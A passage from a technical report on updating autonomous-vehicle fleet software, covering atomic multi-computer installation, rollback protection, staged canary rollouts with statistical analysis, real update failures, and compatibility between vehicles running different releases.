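| While computers write their images | Release 10 intact, release 11 incomplete | The vehicle runs release 10 and continues preparing |
| After some computers have voted | Release 10 everywhere, no decision in the gateway | The vehicle runs release 10, and the gateway asks for the votes again |
| After the gateway has recorded its decision | Release 10 everywhere, decision to commit | The gateway sends the order, and all eight switch |
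| After three computers have switched | Three on release 11, five on release 10 | The gateway repeats the order to the other five |
| Before the last reports arrive | Release 11 everywhere | The gateway asks for the missing reports |

The eight computers do not switch at the same instant, so a power cut partway through leaves the vehicle with a mix of releases until the gateway has switched the remaining computers. The vehicle must not drive before then. The order should also specify which release to start, not just a change of slots. Otherwise, a repeated order would make any computer that had already switched go back to release 10.

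If the gateway fails after the vote, a computer that voted yes but has received no order cannot tell whether the gateway committed or cancelled, so it queries the others. If one of them has received the order to commit, they can all follow it. If one voted no, the gateway cannot have committed, and they can all stay on release 10. But if all voted yes and none has received an order, they have to wait.

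Waiting is safe while the vehicle is parked, and a gateway that restarts can read its decision from storage. If the gateway has failed permanently, a technician has to replace it, read the versions on the other seven computers and choose one release for all of them. A standby gateway could avoid the visit, but Uptane's guidance strongly recommends a single active gateway per vehicle, because two could give the computers different sets of updates. The standby should therefore take over only after it has cut off the failed gateway.

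Two-phase commit does not protect against an attacker who controls the gateway and sends different releases to different computers. Some protocols tolerate such false messages, but they need more computing and communication.

The gateway also needs updates. Uptane's guidance recommends updating it before or after the computers behind it, never at the same time, because messages to those computers pass through the gateway. The simplest order is to first install a gateway version that works with both the old and new releases, then update the other computers.

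### Computers without a spare slot

A computer with a single slot has to erase release 10 before it can write release 11, but the gateway can store both images for it. The other computers prepare and vote first. If they all vote yes, the gateway overwrites the image on the single-slot computer and commits only if that succeeds. If repeated attempts fail, it writes the old image back. A 2 MB image takes at least 32 seconds to cross a vehicle network that runs at 500 kilobits per second, and the vehicle cannot drive in the meantime. The method relies on a bootloader that survives every failed attempt.

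Engineers can also avoid the need for a simultaneous change by first sending brake software that accepts both the old and the new message format. Once a vehicle has this software, it can install the new planner at any time, and neither update creates a dangerous mix of versions.

However, a vehicle that missed the first update must install both in the right order. Uptane's guidance recommends removing obsolete images from the Image repository's metadata to hinder rollback attacks, but warns that this may remove an intermediate image that some vehicles still need. Vehicles that have been disconnected for a long time are the most likely to need it.

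### Uptane's three remedies for a failed installation

Uptane does not guarantee atomic installation. Its guidance calls the problem out of scope, partly because manufacturers and suppliers already have their own solutions, but suggests three remedies. Some work much better than others in a truck that can reach neither a server nor a workshop.

The simplest remedy is to report the failure without retrying and let the manufacturer decide what to do, which may mean sending the owner to a dealer. But a monthly truck that installs release 11 just after it leaves coverage cannot deliver its report for 30 days. About four of the 100 monthly vehicles in the example would have mixed releases, and if they kept driving, they would cover about 24,000 km before the operator found out. They should stay parked, but then they could not drive to their contact point, and somebody on site would have to call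 for help.

Trying again works better, because the truck already has the images. If failures have temporary causes, such as a dip in voltage, a second attempt cuts the share of mixed vehicles from 3.9% to 0.02%. But if one failure in ten comes from a worn-out memory chip that fails every time, about 0.4% of vehicles, or four in the fleet, would stay mixed however often they tried. According to Uptane's guidance, trying again suits computers with too little storage to go back to the old version. If such a computer has a worn-out chip, a remote truck is out of service until a technician arrives.

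With two-phase commit, the computer with the worn-out chip votes no, and the truck continues with release 10 on all eight computers. That set is consistent but still has the fault that release 11 corrects, so any restriction on release 10 must stay in force. For remote vehicles, it makes sense to combine the methods by trying several times during preparation, cancelling the update if those attempts fail, and storing a report to send at the next contact.

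### A check at every start

Bielawski and colleagues recommend that the bootloader always check the integrity of a computer's software before running it. The gateway can run a similar check on the whole vehicle. Each time the vehicle starts, the gateway reads the software version on each computer and compares the resulting manifest with an approved list. The manufacturer signs this list and sends it with the release, so the check works without a server connection. If the manifest does not fully match either release 10 or release 11, autonomous driving stays disabled.

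The gateway should query each computer for the version it is running now instead of reading a stored report. Under Uptane's guidance, a computer needs to write and sign a new version report only after an installation, so the stored report may be wrong if the computer later falls back to its old slot. The gateway can include a new random number in each query, and the computer can sign that number along with its response, so that an attacker cannot replay an old response.

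A computer may fail to respond in time even when there is no software mismatch. Suppose each vehicle starts ten times a day and each computer fails to respond in time once in 100,000 starts. The fleet would then have 0.8 false alarms a day, so the gateway should repeat the query before it blocks the vehicle. If there is a mismatch, the gateway can finish an interrupted update or rewrite the wrong image from its own storage. It can also correct a spare computer that came with different software and was fitted during a repair.

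A warning may achieve little unless the system also blocks operation. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's losses, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function. Staff did not normally review such messages, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. The start-up check automates this double-check, but because it only compares versions, it will not detect a fault in an approved release or a compromised computer that reports a false version.

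### One release or independent modules

The approved list should cover models, maps and calibrations as well as code. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend shipping a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in one signed package with its calibrations and the code that prepares its input and processes its output. If the old code supplied brightness values from 0 to 255 and the new network expected values from 0 to 1, the network's detections would be unreliable even though neither file was corrupt. They therefore recommend that, before activation, the vehicle check that data formats match and that models reach set thresholds for accuracy and confidence.

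Calibrations need special treatment because many are specific to one vehicle. The exact angle of a roof camera, for example, is measured on each vehicle, so a release for the whole fleet cannot contain it. The release can only specify the format and include a program that converts the existing numbers. The vehicle should convert a copy and keep the original, since the old software will need it if the vehicle has to return to the previous release.

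Maps change more often than code. Waymo changed the maps of its entire fleet on the same day that one of its vehicles drove into flood water, which would have been difficult if every map change had to wait for a complete release. A reasonable compromise is to tie the map's format to the release and let its contents change between releases.

Some engineers would give other parts the same freedom. Each module would have a versioned interface, which is a numbered definition of the messages it accepts and sends. A planner that supports versions 2 and 3 would work with any perception software that provides either. Bhattacharjee and Shi argue for the single transaction, but they also describe a shift towards such modules as manufacturers replace dozens of small computers with a few powerful ones. Updates become smaller, and the vehicle can reverse them one module at a time.

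A truck that connects only briefly may get a fix weeks earlier if the download is smaller. If only one computer has to change, the risk of a failed installation also falls from 3.9% to 0.5%, and a failure leaves the old set in place.

The weakness of this approach is that an interface definition may leave out something that affects driving. The same two authors warn that components often rely on timing that nobody has written down. The pedestrian network in their example changes the timing of messages but could still pass a check of the message format. Engineers can add time limits to the definition, but they have to think of every property the planner depends on. There is also more to test, because five modules with three supported versions each make 243 combinations, compared with three if the modules change together.

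Independent updates suit entertainment software and map data in a fixed format. For perception, prediction, planning and control, installing one release on all the computers is safer unless engineers have tested every combination of versions that the interfaces allow.

### Going back to an older release

A release can install correctly and then fail to start. If a computer has two slots, its bootloader can return to the old version after, say, three failed starts. The vehicle's computers then have different releases, so the start-up check has to keep the vehicle parked while the gateway orders the other seven computers to return to the old version too.

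Every computer must therefore keep its old image until the gateway marks the new release as permanent. A 1,000 km trial takes five days in the example fleet, and during that time the vehicle has no free slot for release 12.

The old software must also work with the data it will receive. While Knight was losing money, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag with its new meaning, so they triggered the old function on all eight servers, and the losses grew. A vehicle that returns to release 10 could have similar trouble with a map in release 11's format.

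Returning to an earlier release conflicts with the defence against rollback attacks. Uptane uses a release counter for each image and refuses to install an image whose counter is lower than the previous one's. Suppose release 11 closes a security hole and raises the counter from 4 to 5. If the operator later tries to reinstall release 10, the vehicle rejects it just as it would reject the same image from an attacker.

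A manufacturer could avoid the conflict by never raising the counter, but Uptane's guidance advises against this because an attacker who broke into the Director could then install any old image. It recommends raising the counter only when it is critical that vehicles never return to earlier images. Releases between two such increases share a counter value, so the operator can move vehicles between them by sending new metadata. To go further back, staff must give the old image a higher counter value and sign it with keys kept offline. A truck that connects once a month may not receive this metadata for 30 days.

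An automatic return to the second slot is easier, because the old image is already in the vehicle and Uptane checks its counter at installation. However, some processors also check a counter at start-up, which may be stored in fuses that can only count upwards. If the vehicle raises this counter when it first starts release 11 and that release then fails, the processor also rejects release 10 and has nothing left to run. The vehicle should therefore raise the counter only at the end of the trial. Until then, an attacker who can make release 11 fail, for example by cutting the power during every start, can force the vehicle back to release 10 and its security hole.

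Computers with one slot are harder to restore because the gateway must write release 10 back to them as a new installation, which they reject if the counter has risen. The manufacturer can avoid this by publishing release 11 with the counter still at 4 and raising it to 5 in later metadata, once the release has proved reliable. However, vehicles that connect monthly then remain vulnerable to rollback attacks until they receive that metadata.

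### Protecting the update path

A vehicle can recover from most bad updates if it can still receive another. NASA's Viking 1 lander, on Mars since July 1976, probably lost that ability because of a change to its battery settings.

*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes the loss of the lander. One of the lander's two receivers had failed, and the other was permanently connected to an antenna that had to point at Earth. The lander needed the pointing data in its computer both to send and to receive. Because the batteries were wearing out, engineers sent a new charging sequence on 19 November 1982, but the transmission they expected in return never came. The team soon realised that the sequence had overwritten the pointing data. NASA's own history of the mission also attributes the loss to a faulty command but dates the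 end of operations to 11 November.

In January 1982 engineers had added a fallback program to the lander that would start transmissions automatically if no command arrived for about two months. They intended it for a failure of the remaining receiver, and it used the same antenna and pointing data, so it did not help.

Mudgway's log of the rescue attempt shows that several transmissions in early December were useless because staff had left out a required sequence of 256 bits. They also needed new ground software to send longer series of commands, and first used it in February 1983. In April, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that contact probably could not be restored. The overwritten data are the likely cause, but this could not be confirmed because the lander never responded. The team had also considered a stuck antenna and a computer shut down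 by low voltage.

NASA later lost Mars Global Surveyor after a similar error. According to Scientific American, an update put antenna data in the wrong part of the orbiter's memory and altered the instructions for its solar panels. A command five months later drove a panel past its limit. The orbiter then turned one battery towards the sun. Its system registered the resulting heat as a full charge and stopped charging, so the orbiter probably lost power within hours.

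A vehicle's update path includes the modem, the update program, the trusted keys, the clock and the bootloaders. Ordinary releases should not be able to write to the memory that holds these parts. When one of them needs an update, the vehicle should keep a working copy of the old version. Bielawski and colleagues call a backup essential for any bootloader that an update can replace.

Modem software is especially awkward to update because it can pass every test in a parked truck and still fail to connect at the edge of the mine. A truck that connects monthly should treat new modem software as provisional until its first successful contact, and return to the old version if it has not connected after, say, 35 days. The operator should therefore release modem software separately from driving software. If the two formed one release, returning to the old version after a missed contact would also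 remove the safety fix. A drive port that works without the modem gives a technician another way to access the truck's computers.

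## Releasing an update in waves when vehicles report late

Even if a vehicle can go back to its old software, it is exposed to any fault in the new software until it does. If all 1,000 vehicles in the example fleet activate a faulty release on the same night, the whole fleet has the fault the next morning. Operators therefore release an update in waves. A small group, which engineers often call the canary group, runs the release first, and the other vehicles follow only if that group has no serious trouble.

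### Testing before the first wave

Bhattacharjee and Shi describe several tests for a new release before it controls any vehicle on the road. In a replay test, engineers run recorded sensor data through the new software and compare its output with the old version's. In simulation, the software drives through millions of artificial situations, including rare ones. In shadow mode, it runs on real vehicles alongside the old version, which stays in control.

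Replay and shadow mode can't show the effects of the new software's decisions, because the old software controls the vehicle. If the new planner would have braked earlier, for example, neither method shows how the driver behind would have reacted. Simulation can show such reactions, but only as accurately as its developers have modelled them.

Shadow mode can test a new release over a long distance without endangering anyone. The 700 nightly vehicles drive 140,000 km a day, so they can cover about 3 million km in three weeks. Engineers then review the moments when the new release disagreed with the installed one. But three weeks is a long time to hold back a safety fix, and each vehicle needs enough computing power to run both versions at once. A truck without coverage also has to store its results until it reconnects.

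### What fifty vehicles can reveal

Suppose a new fault causes *r* dangerous events per kilometre on average, and the events are independent. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* kilometres without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The 50 vehicles in a first wave together drive 10,000 km a day. To rule out a rate above one event per million km, they would have to drive 3 million km without an event, which takes 300 days. The table shows the probability of at least one event in a shorter time.

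| Rate of the new fault | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 km | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One per 10,000 km | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One per 50,000 km | 18% | 75% | Over 99% |
| One per million km | 1% | 7% | 26% |

A first wave can catch obvious faults within days but will usually miss rare ones. Waymo's school bus fault went undetected in this way, and most of the fleet already had the release by the first known event.

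Zoox's smoke fault was even rarer. According to NHTSA, the affected software had been on the road since 23 April 2026, and the only known event came 58 days later. If Zoox's 105 vehicles each drove 200 km a day, as in the example fleet, they covered about 1.2 million km in that time. A first wave of ten vehicles would have needed 20 months to cover the same distance.

Real events are also less independent than the formula assumes. All seven Waymo vehicles that entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026 did so on the same day. A fault like this may cause no events for months and then several in one afternoon, when a particular layout of cones appears on a busy route. Distance driven without an event is therefore weak evidence if the first wave keeps to a few familiar streets.

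Because dangerous events are rare, engineers also count more frequent ones, such as hard braking. Suppose 50 vehicles on the old release each drive about 200 km a day and brake hard once every 500 km, which gives about 20 events a day in total. If the count rises to 40 on the new release, one day is enough to detect the doubling, because chance alone would produce a count that high on only about 1 day in 20,000. A 10% rise takes about 20 days to stand out from normal variation.

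Tracking hard braking can miss faults that make the software overlook a hazard, because the vehicle then doesn't brake for it. Waymo's vehicles, for example, entered freeway construction zones at speed. In the school bus case, NHTSA reports that Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the number of vehicles passing stopped buses. Monitoring therefore has to include traffic violations. Bhattacharjee and Shi would also track response times, power use and how often vehicles return to the old version.

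### Rules for widening, pausing and reversing

The first wave should include vehicles of every hardware build in the fleet, and they should drive in conditions where the changed software matters. For example, a release that changes how vehicles respond to school buses needs a trial during term time. The vehicles should also be close to technicians who can recover them if the release fails.

For a routine release in a fleet with daily contact, a plan might look like this:

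| Stage | Vehicles on the new release | Length of stage | Total distance by the end | Rate ruled out if there is no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 50 | 3 days | 30,000 km | Above one per 10,000 km |
| Second wave | 250 | 4 days | 230,000 km | Above one per 77,000 km |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 14 days | 3 million km | Above one per million km |

It is better to measure each wave by distance driven than by days, since vehicles may stand idle during a storm or a holiday. Monitoring should continue after the last wave, because only the whole fleet drives far enough to reveal rare faults.

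Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend automatic monitors that compare updated vehicles with those still on the old release and stop the rollout if the difference is statistically significant. The comparison helps to exclude causes other than the new release, such as snow, which makes both groups brake more.

The monitors need to know which version each vehicle was running at the time of an incident. The Austin school district reported five more school bus incidents in November 2025, the month Waymo installed its hotfix. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), they happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. The operator should speed up the rollout if such incidents involve vehicles still waiting for a fix, and improve the fix if they involve updated vehicles.

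A sensible rule is to pause the rollout after the first serious event and look for its cause. One event in the first 30,000 km is suspicious but not conclusive, because a release that averages one per million km would still produce at least one in that distance 3% of the time.

Reversing the update is a separate decision, because it brings back the old fault. If the new release causes one event per 50,000 km and the old one causes an equally serious event per million km, vehicles should return to the old release. If the new fault is rarer or milder than the old one, they should keep the new release while engineers correct it.

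### Four faulty releases

Faulty updates to privately owned cars and office computers show how such rules can fail. On 13 November 2023, the electric-truck maker Rivian sent out an update that left the central screens of some vehicles black, though the vehicles could still drive. In a statement quoted in Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*, Rivian's head of software said staff had sent "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates" instead of the version that passed beta testing.

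Owners contacted support staff who did not yet know about the problem, according to InsideEVs. Rivian told Green Car Reports that it stopped the release within 90 minutes, after it had affected about 3% of customers, and prepared a way to restore the old software remotely within 36 hours. The company had warned that some vehicles might need physical repair, but this proved unnecessary, so 404 Media later corrected its headline.

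Rivian's beta test could not prevent the failure because customers received a different file from the one testers had used. An update server can block this mistake by checking that each file it sends has the same hash as the file the previous wave ran. A fixed limit on the number of vehicles in the first wave also helps, because it applies even before anyone notices a problem.

A much larger failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike published a faulty configuration file for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached about 8.5 million devices in those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, so Microsoft published instructions for repairing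 them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software had returned to about 99% of its usual level.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a configuration file that used 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had not caused crashes because they accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, starting with its own staff, but not its configuration files. It has since begun releasing those to a canary group first and then in successive waves.

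The equivalent files in an autonomous vehicle are maps and policies. Although they contain no code, a routine map change can go out in waves like any other release. An urgent restriction may justify sending the file to every vehicle at once.

In the Jeep case, the fault affected vehicles while they were moving. Jeep's maker, FCA US, sent the update on Friday, 10 October 2025, and owners reported sudden losses of power over the weekend, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The update was for the telematics module, which handles the vehicle's wireless communication. It could disrupt the module's messages to the computer that controls the hybrid drive, causing that computer to reset.

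NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles, and The Car Guide's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and telephoned FCA US, which opened its investigation the same day. It later found 235 potentially related reports and service records, all received between 10 and 14 October. It knew of no accidents or injuries. The update was only meant to change the communication module, but an automatic count of power losses among updated vehicles might have revealed the problem days earlier.

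FCA US stopped the power losses with what its filing calls an update to the "backend policy", but was still developing a permanent remedy. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) describes the interim measure as a return to the old software. By then, many owners had already had their vehicles towed to a dealer.

Tesla had a milder case in 2026, when its version 2026.8.6 could leave the rear-view camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), Tesla's engineers learned of the fault on 10 April from one of the company's own test cars. Tesla stopped the release that day and sent out a corrected version the next. The fault affected only cars with an older computer, Hardware 3, but 218,868 of them were running or had run the faulty version. A first wave with enough of these cars,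 and a check of the camera image at every start, would probably have caught the fault sooner.

By the May filing, more than 99.92% of the affected cars had the correction, leaving fewer than about 175 without it. That is a very good result after 40 days, but all 218,868 cars had received the faulty version, so the figure doesn't show how quickly cars that rarely connect would get a fix.

### Including vehicles that rarely connect

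The simplest first wave is the first 50 vehicles to make contact on the day of release. In the example fleet, this would mean about 48 vehicles that connect nightly and two that connect weekly, with an 80% chance of none that connect monthly. The monthly vehicles may work on unpaved roads among mining machines, so success in a city is weak evidence that the release will work for them.

Long disconnection can also cause faults. Suppose a new release records more data and fills the vehicle's storage after ten days without an upload. A seven-day trial on vehicles that connect nightly would not reveal the fault, because they upload their data every night. Vehicles that connect monthly would all run out of storage on day 10, after the trial had ended successfully.

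The remedy is to give each connectivity group its own first wave, for example 50 vehicles that connect nightly, 10 that connect weekly and 5 that connect monthly. The second wave of nightly vehicles can then start once the first has done well, without waiting for the monthly ones. Five monthly vehicles still provide little evidence, because the 30,000 km they drive together in a month can rule out only problems that occur more than once per 10,000 km.

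Their results can also take 60 days to arrive. The operator can avoid most of the first month's wait by choosing five vehicles that are about to make contact, and most of the second month's by fitting them with satellite transmitters that send a short status message every day. The operator could also take ten vehicles that normally connect every night and switch off their update link for a month, while keeping their link to remote staff. This would expose the storage fault on day 10, but it would not show how well the software works in a mine.

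### Interpreting silence after an update

If 45 of 50 vehicles report a successful update and five report nothing, the success rate is between 90% and 100%. A dashboard that counts only the reports it receives will show 100%. The other five vehicles may be out of coverage, or the update may have left them unable to start or connect.

Silence after an update is stronger evidence of failure when a working vehicle would rarely be silent for that long. Suppose 1% of installations leave a vehicle unable to report, a working vehicle that reports nightly misses two nights in a row 0.25% of the time, and a working vehicle that reports monthly is more than five days late 10% of the time. If the vehicle that reports nightly is silent for two nights, the chance that the update has failed is about 80%, but if the one that reports monthly has not reported by day 35, the chance is only about 9%.

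The operator can still count both as failures after those deadlines, so that somebody checks on them. But the rule for pausing the release has to allow for false alarms. With five monthly vehicles in the first wave, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be late for ordinary reasons, so pausing for a single late vehicle would hold up many good releases. The chance that two or more will be late for ordinary reasons is 8%.

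A network failure can stop many vehicles from reporting at once, so the operator should compare updated vehicles with those at the same site that still run the old release. The network is the likely cause if both groups stop reporting, and the release is if only the updated vehicles do. CrowdStrike used a similar measure to track its recovery, comparing the number of machines online with the week before. That number normally varies by about 1%, so the method would reveal a large failure but not the loss of a few machines.

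### Pausing a release that vehicles already hold

An operator can stop offering a release at once, but vehicles that have already downloaded it do not receive notice of the withdrawal until they next connect. Uptane allows a server to push updates or wait for vehicles to request them. According to Uptane's deployment guidance, the two methods differ little in practice, because even a server that pushes updates can reach only vehicles that are online.

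Suppose the example fleet's vehicles activate a release as soon as they receive it, and the operator withdraws it after two days. By then, about 57 weekly and 7 monthly vehicles are running it while out of contact. Together they drive another 107,000 km before they receive the withdrawal notice. If the release causes one dangerous event per 50,000 km, about two more events occur over that distance. Any portable drives that carry the release also remain a risk until their bundles expire.

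A faulty release that is withdrawn quickly reaches few disconnected vehicles. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect computers that were offline during the 78 minutes it was available. In that time, on average, fewer than one of the 100 vehicles that connect monthly would make contact. A fault that takes days to appear is more dangerous for these vehicles, because by then some will have received the release and gone out of coverage.

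The operator can keep the downloaded release dormant until a signed go-ahead arrives. If the go-ahead follows a seven-day trial on 50 vehicles that connect nightly, the effect on the 23 vehicles that connect monthly and make contact during that week depends on how the go-ahead reaches them.

| How the go-ahead arrives | Extra distance on the old release | Expected events from the old fault |
|---|---|---|
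| At the next monthly contact | 140,000 km | 0.14 |
| By broadcast on day 7 | 16,000 km | 0.016 |

The old fault causes one event per million km. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the release has a new fault that causes one event per 50,000 km. If it does, the 23 vehicles would have 2.8 events in a month, and there is a 75% chance that the fault shows up in the first wave within the week. Requiring the go-ahead therefore prevents 0.042 events on average, both for trucks that can receive a broadcast and for those that have to wait for their next contact. That is enough to make the requirement worthwhile for the first group but not for the second, where it does more harm than good.

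### Speed against caution

The operator can use the same comparison to decide how long to hold back an urgent fix from the rest of the fleet. The fleet drives 200,000 km a day, so the old fault causes 0.2 events a day. Suppose again that the fix has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that causes one event per 50,000 km, and that the operator needs two days to notice and stop it. If every vehicle gets the fix at once, the fleet drives 400,000 km in those two days, and the new fault, if present, causes 8 events. Given the 2% chance of the fault, the expected number is 0.16 events.

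Even a perfect trial could prevent no more than 0.16 events, so waiting longer than 0.8 days cannot be worthwhile. In that time the first wave drives 8,000 km and has only a 15% chance of encountering the new fault. Waiting a full day raises that chance to 18%, which prevents an average of just 0.027 events. During that day, the old fault would cause an average of 0.19 events in the other 950 vehicles, so the wait does about seven times as much harm as good. The seven-day plan for routine releases would be worse still, because it would add 1.17 events from the old fault.

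Infrequent contact spreads the events caused by a faulty release over a longer period but doesn't change their number. If the release is offered for two days, only about 7 of the 100 vehicles that connect monthly receive it, but each runs it for 30 days, so together they drive about as far on it as all 100 would in two days.

The 2% is the least certain number here. An operator might base it on one serious new fault in 50 past releases, but the 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.05% to about 11%. Even at 11%, a one-day wait allows more events than it prevents. This result also assumes that the two faults cause equally serious events. If the new fault could kill people and the old one only dents bumpers, a longer trial is justified.

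Waiting makes more sense if a restriction already protects the fleet. If the restriction removes 90% of the old danger, the best trial lasts about 2.3 days, but it prevents only about 0.01 more events than releasing the fix at once. For a routine release that corrects no dangerous fault, waiting only delays new features, so the operator can follow the full plan.

Even an urgent fix is worth trialing for a few hours, because faults like those at Rivian and Jeep can appear very soon after an update. Holding back the other 950 vehicles for three hours adds an expected 0.024 dangerous events. If one release in 100 has such a fault, the trial is worthwhile when catching the fault prevents at least 2.4 dangerous events. The operator can avoid most of the delay by activating the fix on 50 vehicles at the depot in the afternoon and offering it to the others when they connect that night.

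## Operating a fleet that runs several software versions

During any rollout, some vehicles have the new release and others don't. In a fleet where some vehicles stay disconnected for long periods, there is always more than one version running, because the operator publishes the next release before the last vehicle has received the previous one.

Suppose the operator of the example fleet publishes a release every ten days, and every vehicle installs the newest one at each contact. Five days after a release, the fleet looks like this:

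| Release | Nightly contact | Weekly contact | Monthly contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 700 | 143 | 17 | 860 |
| One behind | 0 | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Two behind | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Three behind | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

If two of these vehicles met at random, they would be running different releases 25% of the time. But a truck at a mine meets only other trucks at that mine. If those trucks all belong to the monthly group and contact their servers on different days, 72% of their encounters are between trucks running different releases.

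### Where versions meet

The operator can update the server and the remote staff's screens at any time, so they often run newer software than the vehicles. Suppose command 7 once made a truck creep forward for a better view. Engineers believe no truck still uses it, so they reassign the number to a new "hold" command. A truck that has been offline for a month still runs the old software, so it rolls forward when a remote assistant presses "hold". The screen confirms that the truck received the command, so the assistant sees nothing wrong until the truck's position changes. A number that had never been used would have been safer, because the truck would have ignored it and requested help again. Staff would then have noticed repeated requests from trucks on the same release.

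Map services cause similar trouble. Bhattacharjee and Shi warn that if a cloud map service changes its data format, the vehicle software may need to change at the same time, which a disconnected vehicle cannot do. Suppose the service used to mark closed roads with a yes-or-no field, but now puts the start and end of each closure in a new field and leaves the old one empty. A vehicle running an old release finds no closure and enters the closed road. Its log contains no error, so staff discover the fault only when they notice that all the vehicles entering closed roads run the same release. An emergency restriction sent as a map change can fail in the same way, so the operator should test such restrictions on the oldest release still in use.

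Vehicles on different releases can also misread each other's messages. In a platoon, trucks drive close together and each radios its braking to the truck behind. Suppose the old release sends braking as a percentage of the maximum, and the new one sends it in metres per second squared. A leader on the new release brakes hard and sends 6. A follower on the old release reads this as 6% and hardly slows until its radar detects the shrinking gap. If that takes one second at 80 km/h, the follower travels about 22 metres before it brakes equally hard, so a gap of 15 metres ends in a collision. In gentler braking, the gap would shrink whenever a truck on the new release leads one on the old.

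Mines often use a traffic-control system that admits one truck at a time to a narrow junction. Suppose trucks on the old release report "clear" when their front leaves the junction, and the next truck waits three seconds before entering. On the new release, trucks report "clear" when their rear leaves, and the next truck enters at once. A new-release truck following a 15-metre old-release truck will then enter while most of the truck ahead is still in the junction. At 20 km/h, the overlap lasts 2.7 seconds. Both trucks can read the message, so the only symptom is near misses, always with the older release in front.

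Driverless cars running different software releases may be incompatible even if they exchange no messages. Suppose cars on release 10 give way to any vehicle that edges forward, while cars on release 11 edge forward to see better and then wait. If one of each meets at a junction, both stand still. Each car's log shows correct behaviour, and the operator sees only long waits where its own vehicles meet. A time limit on waiting should resolve this, and the cars need one anyway because human drivers also hesitate.

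### Research on mixed versions

Little research exists on encounters between vehicles running different software versions, and no published study appears to have tested two releases of the same driving software against each other on the road. *The Smart Highway to Babel* (Amador, Calderón and colleagues, 2023) came closest, simulating two releases of a European protocol that passes warnings from vehicle to vehicle. In the simulation, a car standing beside an eight-lane motorway sent a warning once a second to all traffic on a 4 km stretch, and the other vehicles repeated it.

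In this simulation, vehicles with Release 1 repeated the warning far more often than necessary. The number of transmissions fell by more than a factor of ten when a quarter of the vehicles had Release 2, and by a factor of almost 30 when all of them had it. The share of vehicles that received the warning hardly changed, so the old release wasted radio capacity but did not reduce safety. The researchers expect worse results when several vehicles send warnings at once, because the needless repeats can block more important messages.

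They also assumed that the two releases could read each other's messages. If Release 1 vehicles cannot read the new messages, a warning can be lost before it reaches a distant area. In one forwarding method, a vehicle hands the message to the farthest neighbour it has detected. That neighbour may run Release 1 and be unable to process the message, in which case no other vehicle forwards it. The sender has no reason to avoid this neighbour, because it can still read the neighbour's routine position messages.

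Other researchers study vehicles that share what their sensors detect, so that one vehicle can use another's view around a corner. Vehicles can exchange detections, which are boxes with a position, size and heading. Or they can exchange features, the intermediate numbers inside a neural network, which contain more information but are useful only to a network that represents the world the same way.

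Networks with identical designs may still be unable to use each other's features well. *HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested a vehicle with three partners whose networks had the same design and training data as its own. One partner's network had trained jointly with the vehicle's, and the other two had trained separately. On recordings of real traffic, sharing features was slightly less accurate than sharing only boxes, even though features are richer data. The scores were 0.238 and 0.245 on a strict measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

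Their remedy is to test compatibility when vehicles meet. The vehicle decodes its partner's features with its own network and compares the result with the boxes the partner reports. If the two agree, the vehicles share features, and otherwise they share boxes. This raised the score to 0.306. The test takes 9.4 milliseconds per partner and frame, and one frame is enough if both vehicles can see at least ten of the same objects.

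Retraining a network for a new release may make it incompatible in the same way, but the experiment did not test this directly. The incompatible networks had also been trained by a different method, and Song and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Within one fleet, a simpler check is possible because the release number identifies the exact network. A vehicle can look up whether engineers have approved a given pair of releases for sharing features.

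Researchers have also designed interfaces that stay the same when the networks change. In *STAMP* (2025), each vehicle translates its features into one shared format and back, so four versions need four translators instead of one for each of the six pairs. In *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (Bae and Ahn, 2026), vehicles send only bounding boxes, which the receiving vehicle converts into features that its own network can use. This takes 120 bytes per vehicle per frame. Across 64 test cases with unfamiliar partners, the method scored 36% higher than the best earlier one. Boxes suit a fleet with mixed releases because their meaning stays the same, even though a new network may change how a vehicle finds a pedestrian.

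### Rules for messages between versions

Every message should carry its format version and the sender's release number. The receiver needs the format version to know whether it can read the message, and the release number because two releases can use the same format differently, like the trucks that report "clear" at different moments. A receiver that does not recognise the format should discard the message, rely on its own sensors and keep a larger distance. It must never treat an unreadable message as a sign that the road is clear.

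Vehicles that support several formats should use the newest one they have in common. If three trucks in a platoon support formats 2 to 4, 3 to 5, and 2 to 3, they use format 3. A fourth truck that supports only formats 1 and 2 cannot join and has to follow at a normal distance.

The oldest participant can limit all the others. Amador and colleagues give the example of a newer Wi-Fi standard for vehicles. Devices that use it can communicate over a channel twice as wide as the previous standard's, but they fall back to the narrower channel when they detect older equipment.

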